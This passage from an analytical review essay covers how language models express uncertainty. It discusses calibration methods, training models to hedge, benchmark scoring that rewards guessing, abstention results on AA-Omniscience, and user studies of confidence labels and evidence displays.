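Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, and the request for a probability added little. This is probably because a model given only the question might well start with a full sentence, which makes a terse answer improbable however confident the model is. A finding that stated confidence is better or worse than token probabilities may therefore depend on the prompt. The weak correlation that Zhang and colleagues found is less likely to depend on it in this way, because their models chose from fixed options and removing the request for a rating had little effect on the probabilities.

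Kim and Kang also inserted answers they had chosen and had the model write only the probability. The stated probabilities barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and they were higher for the model's own wrong answers. So a model that had dated Orlik's appointment to 1927 might rate 1931 no higher, even when someone supplied that date.

Letting a model reason first can make its stated confidence more informative. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Semantic entropy computed from ten answers had an AUROC of 0.88. Better answers don't fully explain the improvement. On questions of fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to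 53%.

A separate model that read only the reasoning gave similar confidence figures. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden record of its confidence and must generate alternatives before it can report how uncertain it is. That goes too far, because a model can fail to report information that a probe finds in its hidden states. But if the stated figure mostly summarises the alternatives in the reasoning, it will be high whenever the reasoning contains only one year for Orlik, whether or not that year is correct.

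### Whether "perhaps" has a stable meaning

A model might use hedging words differently from people but still use them consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" for answers it repeats 90% of the time, a user could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets.

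For each sentence with a hedge, they sampled more answers and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares for each hedge. If three sentences with "I think" had shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value of "I think" for that model and question set would be 0.8.

The hedges had similar values. Within a question set, the standard deviation of these values averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. If the mean were 0.70 and the standard deviation 20% of that, most hedges would fall between 0.56 and 0.84. The values also shifted between subjects. When the researchers used a hedge's average to predict the agreement behind new sentences, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same question set and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

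When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges, their order looked more stable. For 11 of the 13 models, the rankings on different question sets had an average correlation of at least 0.68. When they left out unhedged answers, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for one small Qwen model. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but usually much less from whether it writes "probably 1931" or "possibly 1931".

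### Inserting hedges that match the samples

If models don't hedge faithfully, developers can train them to. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, have the model produce its own training data:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Split each answer into assertions. The researchers skipped this step because nearly all their short answers contained only one.
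3. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
4. Convert the share into a hedge, using research on how people understand such words. A share above 0.9 becomes "certain", 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.2 to 0.3 becomes "unlikely", and 0.1 or less becomes "impossible".
5. Have another model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is possible."

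They then fine-tune the model on the hedged answers, including those it gave only once. The ten answers about Orlik would produce these examples:

| Year | Times given | Other answers that agree | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 5 | 4 of 9 | possible |
| 1931 | 3 | 2 of 9 | unlikely |
| 1929 | 1 | 0 of 9 | impossible |
| 1934 | 1 | 0 of 9 | impossible |

Some users of the trained model would get the answer that Orlik is unlikely to have taken up the chair in 1931, the year the obituary gives. That answer accurately describes the model's samples but misleads users about the evidence. "Impossible" would be too strong even as a description of the samples, since each of those years appeared once in ten attempts.

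Eikema and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. They scored faithfulness, or how well a model's wording matches its uncertainty, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training on answers that included hedges. On two question sets not used in training, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

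Many of the resulting answers would puzzle a reader. On PopQA, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, it labeled 34% of its answers impossible and another 20% almost impossible. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. "I don't know" would be clearer than naming someone and saying that the answer is unlikely.

This training teaches a model to express only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among its samples. If a misprint has led the model to give the wrong year, 1927, in all ten samples, the answers all agree and the hedge is "certain". A model that used to state that year plainly would now call it certain, and the faithfulness score would count that as a success. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

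### Training on entropy-derived targets

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) also starts from repeated answers, but uses an answer key to convert disagreement into a probability of error. A program embeds the sampled answers, records the similarity of each pair in a matrix, and computes an entropy from the matrix. If answers with the same year had identical embeddings and answers with different years had unrelated ones, the ten answers about Orlik would have an entropy of 1.17, the same as their semantic entropy.

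Entropy isn't a probability, so the next step is to fit a curve called Platt scaling to questions whose answers the researchers have already marked:

chance of error = 1/(1 + e^(−(A × entropy + B)))

The program picks the A and B that best match the marks. If it picks A = 2 and B = −2, the question about Orlik, with an entropy of 1.17, gets a target of 58%, and the question about Newton, with an entropy of 0, gets 12%.

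The last step is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to increase its reward. The model receives a question and an answer it gave earlier, generates reasoning about its uncertainty, and outputs the chance that the answer is wrong. The reward is 1 − max(0.05, |stated − target|). With a target of 58%, a stated chance of 30% gives a reward of 0.72, and any figure within five points of the target gives the maximum of 0.95. After training, the model can produce a figure without generating repeated answers.

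Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general-knowledge questions and also tested it on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which they had not used in training. They compared their method with one that rewards the model when its stated confidence matches whether its answer was marked right or wrong.

| Method | Calibration error, general knowledge | AUROC, general knowledge | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
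|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 0.519 | 32.2% | 0.538 |
| No training, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Trained on right/wrong marks | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Trained on entropy targets | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The entropy targets produced much better calibration, but they ranked answers no better than the marks did. In mathematics, the model's stated confidence nearly matched its accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Results from one model of this size are also limited evidence of how the method would work on others.

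The marks let the method correct for consistent errors on average, but not identify individual ones. If the model always answers 1927 because of a misprint, the entropy is 0 and the target is 12%, the same as for Newton. The 12% reflects how often unanimous answers were wrong in the marked set, so it would be far too low for a subject where 40% of unanimous answers are wrong.

The target also depends only on the question. The target for Orlik is 58% whether the model is rating 1927 or 1931, although the model gave one year more often and the obituary supports the other. Training on right/wrong marks does distinguish between answers and could in principle teach a model to doubt some consistent errors. The slightly higher AUROC from that training on general knowledge is compatible with this, but the difference is too small to show it.

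### The argument that tests teach guessing

Even a model that can estimate its chance of being right may have learned to guess when that chance is low. Kalai and colleagues trace this to test scoring. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess about Orlik with a 12% chance of being right therefore earns 0.12 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

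Suppose two models have each stored the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only correct answers earn credit, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 false answers. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained errors.

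Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. If a model's chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for declining, when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
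| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

For t to be the break-even confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t). The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 75%, but its own formula gives 3. At 3, a model that is 50% confident in the answer 1927 would score an average of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline.

A tester could ask the same questions with several different penalties for wrong answers and check whether the model answers only when its chance of being right is above the break-even point. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. It tests how the model acts on its uncertainty, so the model doesn't have to state probabilities, which can sound unnatural, as in their example "I'm 1/365 certain".

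The calculation proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't prove that today's models guess because of how they are scored. Developers also train models on human preferences, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much each influence contributes to guessing. Researchers could test the effect of scoring by training two copies of a model identically except for the penalty for wrong answers.

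Another objection is that a penalty only helps if the model's confidence is sound. A model that is 95% confident in a misprinted date should answer under every penalty in the table, because a penalty doesn't lower its confidence in a consistent error.

Models may also fail to act on their own confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then told them to bet in line with their beliefs at given odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own confidence favored, and for several models the share was less than half. Most of the models had placed sensible bets on a coin toss, so they understood the task.

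In a second experiment, models could use a search tool when they were unsure of an answer, but their use of it was only moderately related to their confidence. Across all the experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent (the average correlation was 0.17). The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest, but Pal and colleagues still give a good reason to test whether a model declines at the right times instead of inferring it from stated confidence.

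Finally, many useful answers don't fit into "right", "wrong" or "I don't know". "In the late 1920s or early 1930s" would be true of Orlik and might be all that a reader needs. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and also that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital pharmacy, for example, should not use the same penalty as a pub quiz. They argue that an arbitrary penalty is acceptable as long as it is stated in the test.

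At least one prominent ranking has moved in this direction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that gave no credit for declining to answer, from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. The replacements included AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index consists of nine tests, including AA-Omniscience and a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. The original version of that exam gave no credit for "I don't know".

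### Abstention on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each with a short, exact answer. Models have to answer from memory, with instructions to answer only if they are confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

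The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the penalty is 1 and the break-even confidence is 50%. The hallucination rate is

incorrect/(incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its net score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. The hallucination rate leaves out the 60 correct answers, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer rather than declining when it doesn't give a right one. Of the 70 answers the model gives, 10 are wrong, or 14%.

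Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has results for a revised version from October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Correct answers | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1, lower effort setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |

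In 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Models have since improved a great deal, and the improvement is more significant because removing easy questions lowers most scores.

Gemini 4 Argon presumably answered fewer than half the questions correctly and declined most of the rest, so its 4% doesn't mean that it has stored the most facts. If it had answered half correctly, it would have got 4% of the other half wrong, or 2% of all questions, for a net score of 48. That would have tied it for second place, but it isn't in the top three.

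The next table gives estimates, based on the published figures, of how some other models' answers divide up. The last column is the share of wrong answers among those marked correct or incorrect. The two models from 2025 took the earlier version of the test. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Share of answers wrong |
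|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |

Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as a model with little knowledge but high reliability. Its hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, though, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, so users had no more reason to believe the answers it gave.

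A model can get a very low hallucination rate with almost no knowledge. If it answers 10 questions out of 100, gets 5 right and declines the other 90, its rate is 5/95, or about 5%, although half of its answers are wrong. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

Learning more can also raise the hallucination rate. Suppose the model that declined 30 questions learns the answers to 20 of them and still gets the same 10 wrong. It now has 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 refusals. Its hallucination rate has risen from 25% to 50%, while the share of its answers that are wrong has fallen from 14% to 11%.

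Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers aren't penalized, but lower if each one loses a point. Based on the estimates in the table, the two would tie at a penalty of about half a point if neither changed how often it declined to answer. A user who can easily check each answer might reasonably prefer Fable, but one who can't check any would do better with Carbon.

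## What the interface shows and what readers do with it

What the interface shows beside an answer partly determines whether a reader can check it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present sources as citations or links. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that the major platforms also warn that their models can make mistakes and advise users to double-check. Neither a link nor a general warning indicates how well the evidence supports a particular claim.

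The warning is the same for every answer, so it can't help an editor decide whether to check Newton's year or Orlik's. Links vary between answers, but a reader has to open one to find out whether the page gives the same year. Even if it does, the page may not have influenced the answer.

Neither display shows the reader most of the signals that researchers measure. Someone who receives the answer "1927" with a link and a warning doesn't see that the model would have given a different year in half of its attempts. The reader also doesn't see the probability of the token "1927", the output of a probe on the hidden states, or the number of training documents that mention Orlik. A patient user can recover a little of this by asking again, or by using OLMoTrace if the model is one of the few with open training text.

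### The same questions every day for ten weeks

A reader who asks a chatbot a question once sees only one answer, and the next day's may differ. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. People marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

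The markers used five criteria. Factuality covered whether the claims were accurate and fairly represented the evidence. Transparency covered whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty, cited good sources and separated fact from opinion. The other three were timeliness, consistency (over time and across different wordings of a question) and civic responsibility, which included balance on democratic questions.

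Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented old figures as current or missed a change of policy, and they attributed claims to sources unevenly. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking the same question every day is a rough version of the sampling that semantic entropy relies on. Over ten weeks, though, a company can update its model and a search can return new pages, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the model was guessing. Even so, the change shows that any single answer a user received was less settled than it looked.

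Full Fact also found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it, which is a clear case of unsupported extrapolation. A model would make the same mistake if it gave England's prescription charge as the British one, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't charge. A link to an official page for England would look impressive beside that claim, but it would support only the amount, not the word "British", and a reader would have to notice which country the page is about. Asking again might not help, since a model could make the same generalization each time.

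The assessment used only 22 questions, chosen for their public importance in one country, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

### Who checks, and how

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, opening the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other people had written on the subject. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking a chatbot for a confidence rating, so few people use the two signals that anyone can get by typing another question.

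The survey relied on self-reports, and people may overstate how often they check. It also found that 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, a figure that excludes errors they missed.

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't necessarily lead people to check. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports on research into people who get news from chatbots and AI search summaries. They seem to prefer these to opening individual stories, even though they know the answers have limits. Relying on such answers may be reasonable for someone who wants the gist of a news story, though a poor choice for an editor about to print a date.

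The way an answer is given can also affect how much people trust it, even when the evidence is the same. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people tended to trust it, even when its information was badly wrong. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition. They suggest that offering ways to verify an answer may restore some scepticism.

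### High and low confidence on the same answer

A confidence label is an obvious alternative to a general warning because it can vary by answer. Warren and colleagues tested several versions in June 2025 on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each participant saw one screenshot of a question and answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug called labetalol. The design was split evenly between correct and wrong answers. The wrong labetalol answer gave a dangerous starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

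There were six displays:

- the answer alone
- a small label beneath the answer, giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, which was 85% for high confidence and 30% for low
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about a sixth of the typical spread between participants.

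In the same four groups, right answers also received an average rating of 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, using them to detect wrong answers would give an AUROC of roughly 0.55, even though readers could have checked the block's acceleration by dividing 4 by 2.

Warren and colleagues put each label on both right and wrong answers. This was a sensible way to measure how much a label influences people, but it meant the labels contained no information about correctness, so paying attention to them couldn't help participants do better. The experiment therefore shows that an inaccurate label can mislead, but not how much an accurate one would help.

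Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one, and differences among the six displays were no longer significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a system by its accuracy. This is true of people who find out whether an answer was right, but someone who asks about Orlik and prints 1927 may never find out, and would then have only a first impression to go on.

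The experiment has other limits. Participants didn't have to act on the answer, couldn't open a source, and judged only one example each. People might learn to use a label, or to ignore it, after seeing a hundred.

### What people think a percentage means

Before the survey and the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight regular chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them possible designs. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. But some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between these meanings during a single interview.

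A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but the disagreement would matter even if only a minority misread the number. A user who takes 85% as the chance that the answer is right expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong, while a user who thinks the system has verified the answer expects no errors and has no reason to open the source.

The interviewees found sources easier to interpret. They saw them as evidence they could inspect, though one admitted skipping them when in a rush and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred short excerpts, shown in a panel that opens within the answer, over bare links, because an excerpt shows which words are supposed to support the claim.

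### One score, a score per step or a score per word

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong on one point, so a single score may hide the part that needs checking. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether finer scores help. They gave 192 American graduates who did not have medical jobs eight hard medical questions each, along with GPT-4o mini's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question and could first open the links in the model's response or use a search panel.

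A quarter of the participants saw no scores. Another quarter saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the argument, with a central claim, the points for and against it, and an uncertainty figure for each. The last group saw each word shaded red according to the probability the model had given it. They could hover over a word to read its score and adjust a slider to hide the lighter shades.

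| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final choices correct | Confidence in own choice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

A useful signal would raise agreement with right answers (first column) and lower agreement with wrong ones (second column). Shading the words raised both by about six points, so the extra agreement did as much harm on wrong answers as it did good on right ones. Overall agreement rose significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but the differences in accuracy between the four groups are not statistically significant. A possible reason is that word probabilities are a poor guide to whether a claim is correct. A model can assign similar probabilities to "usually" and "often" and then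 a high probability to the wrong dose, which a reader might take as confirmed because it is unshaded.

The scores for steps reduced checking instead. Participants who saw them opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarized the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that such a display can discourage independent checking.

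The diagram may have reduced searching by helping people skip searches they didn't need. People who saw the scores for steps searched on 33.9% of the questions the model had got wrong and on 15.7% of those it had got right. The first figure is close to the overall rate for people without scores, whose search rate didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The diagram still didn't make people's choices more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard even with a search engine. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got half of them right.

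The three displays differed in more than granularity, and they looked very different. The bar and the diagram used figures that the model generated about itself, while the shading used token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design as realistic, since each level of detail has its own usual method, but it prevents us from attributing the results to granularity alone. A display that shaded whole claims according to semantic entropy might have had a different effect.

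The scores were also often overconfident on wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately didn't select good scores. Their result is evidence about readers given the kind of signal that is easy to get from a model today. Readers with a better signal might make better decisions.

### Claims linked to evidence

With a score, readers have to trust another number. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) shows them the evidence instead. The system splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. That list of omissions could in principle reveal the nine documents that contradict a correctly cited one.

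The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked. For one draft they used PaperTrail, and for the other an ordinary interface in which clicking a citation opened the passage from the paper.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
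|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability (average rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the changes in trust and usability were statistically significant. Reliance measured how much of the draft's wording participants kept, with 1 meaning that they changed nothing. People who had seen the unsupported claims trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text.

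Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that having to learn a new interface in a session of about 20 minutes left participants with less effort for editing. They also suggest that the display's openness may have made the whole system seem more trustworthy, or that it may have reassured some people and alarmed others, and these effects cancelled out.

The study's design may offer a simpler explanation. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, but the participants were editing a separate draft. To find an unsupported claim in the draft, they had to think of a question about it, read the marked answer and apply what they learned to the draft. They may have trusted the chatbot less without knowing which sentence to change. The reliance measure also counts words rather than errors, so rewriting an accurate paragraph affects it much more than deleting a false figure. The study shows that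 distrust alone doesn't produce much editing, but not whether the edited drafts were more accurate.

### Telling readers what to check first

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included the next action in the display. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, each had to prepare two long answers from Qwen3-8B for a teammate. They could make only five checks per answer. For each check they could open a Wikipedia page, ask a model, judge from their own knowledge or leave the question open.

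In the comparison condition, a program estimated the probability that each sentence was supported and displayed it as low, medium or high. U-Lens used the same underlying estimates for single words, phrases and sentences, and added possible conflicts between parts of the text. It ranked them by priority and explained what might be wrong with each. For example, it might warn that the answer could have mixed up two places, and suggest a web search.

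U-Lens cut the average time from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes. Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items without errors when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also reported less mental effort and wrote better notes for the teammate. Thirteen said it drew their attention to details, such as a birthplace, that they would otherwise have assumed were right.

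Participants found errors more easily than they judged them. Their verdicts on the items they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. But about 97% of the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling every item wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. Participants could leave a judgment open, which may explain part of this shortfall. Still, readers need to be able to tell that a claim is false once the interface has pointed them to it.

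Six participants said that going from one suggested item to the next fragmented their reading, and one said they did not read the unmarked text very carefully. Readers who do this could miss errors the model makes consistently, which signals based on its own uncertainty tend to leave unmarked. Participants could therefore make few wasted checks and still never reach many of the errors.

The study also had no group without any signal, so it shows that U-Lens beat three-level labels but not that the labels were better than no signal. The participants were few and young. Mei and colleagues chose answers with a moderate number of mistakes. A better model makes fewer errors, so a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

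### From ten answers to one label

The comparison condition in U-Lens turned a probability into a label, as most confidence displays have to do in some form. Orlik's year shows that this can lose a lot of information. Suppose a company displays 1927, the most common of the ten sampled answers, with a label of low, medium or high confidence, using 40% and 70% as the cutoffs.

| Stage | Result | What is lost |
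|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 1927 ×5, 1931 ×3, 1929, 1934 | Nothing yet, but no evidence about Orlik has come in |
| Semantic entropy | 1.17 | The four years |
| Estimated chance of being right | 42% | Whether the doubt came from disagreement or from something else |
| Label | Medium | Where the claim falls between 40% and 70% |

The 42% comes from the earlier example of Platt scaling. If the estimates are calibrated, about 59 of 100 claims at 41% will be false, and about 31 of 100 claims at 69%. All 200 are labeled "medium", so an editor with time to check twenty can't tell which to choose, even though the program's estimates rank them. Participants in Mei and colleagues' study likewise complained that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences to be useful.

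The first loss may be the most serious. An editor who saw that the model had also answered 1931 could search for both years, one of which is in the obituary. The editor can't tell from the figure 1.17 what to search for.

Now suppose that the year is part of a longer answer, and that the interface has room for only one score.

| Claim | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Orlik was a botanist | 98% |
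| She was a professor | 97% |
| She had studied botany | 95% |
| She took up the chair in 1927 | 42% |

The average score for the four claims is 83%, which gives the answer the label "high". The lowest score is 42%, which gives "medium". If the claims' errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is the product of their scores, 38%, which gives "low". Each method has a sensible use. The average estimates how many claims are right, and the product estimates the chance that the whole answer is free of errors. But a reader who sees only the label can't tell which method the company chose.

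Readers can interpret the same number in different ways. Suppose the interface displays the average as "83% confident". A reader who takes this as the share of the answer that is accurate is right. One who takes it as the chance that the whole answer is right has more than doubled the real figure of 38%. A third might take it as the share that came from a source, which the number doesn't measure. And a reader who thinks the system has already verified the answer will print 1927, although nobody has checked any documents.

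Showing each claim's score separately would avoid the merging. It wouldn't help with the third and fourth readings, and the word-level experiment shows that more detail can make people more inclined to agree. A plain sentence might do better, such as "Asked ten times, the model gave four different years, most often 1927." Readers would still need to know that the most frequent year isn't necessarily the best supported.

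### Showing the signal or acting on it

A company can use the signal without showing it to readers. When a score is low, its software could search for a document, leave out the claim, decline to answer, or change the wording, as a model trained to hedge would do. The case for this is that readers make little use of what they see. Only 14 people in 1,000 said they always checked, and a label that shifts ratings by 0.15 on a five-point scale is unlikely to stop many people from printing a wrong date.

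When a program marks doubtful claims instead of deleting them, the number of errors removed depends on how many marked claims the reader checks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the program flags 60 of the false ones and 90 of the true ones. If the program deletes all 150, the error rate among the remaining claims falls from 10% to 4.7%. If it marks them instead, and a reader checks a third of them at random and always judges correctly, the reader removes about 20 errors and leaves 80. The reader would have to check every marked claim to remove as many errors as deletion does.

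But deletion also removed 90 true claims, and the reader of the shortened answer doesn't know they existed. For a rare subject, these could include the only correct date. The reader who checked every mark would have kept them all. Deletion also lets the company choose the cutoff for everyone, although errors matter much more in some uses than in others. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment and games.

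If every sample repeats the misprinted year, the software has no basis for deleting it. A display based on the same samples would even mark it "high confidence", which on Warren and colleagues' evidence would make people slightly more inclined to believe it. The case for showing more is therefore much weaker when the signal is agreement between samples than when it is a document, because a reader can see that a passage comes from a doubtful yearbook but can't see why ten samples agree.

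The editor may also have evidence that the software lacks. If the obituary is in a paper archive that no search engine covers, the program cannot settle the question about Orlik itself. Displaying both 1927 and 1931, rather than declining to answer, gives the editor dates to look for in the archive.

Searching before answering avoids much of this conflict. If a low score triggers a search, a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't remove a true claim. When the search finds the obituary, the interface can show the sentence with the date, which is close to what Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for. When it finds nothing, the interface can show that next to the year and list the other years the model gave. The software then uses the score to choose which claims to check, and the reader judges the passage it found or the notice that it found none. A high score shouldn't be enough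 to skip the search when an error would be serious, because a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer can also score high.

None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and there are reasons for caution. Links to evidence didn't lead the NASA researchers to edit more, and the diagram of reasoning steps led people to open fewer sources. A neat excerpt might also discourage a reader from opening the full document, where the next paragraph could show that the obituary is about a different Orlik. A fair test would give people answers containing known errors, let them check as much as they liked, and count both the false claims they finally passed on and the true claims they threw away.
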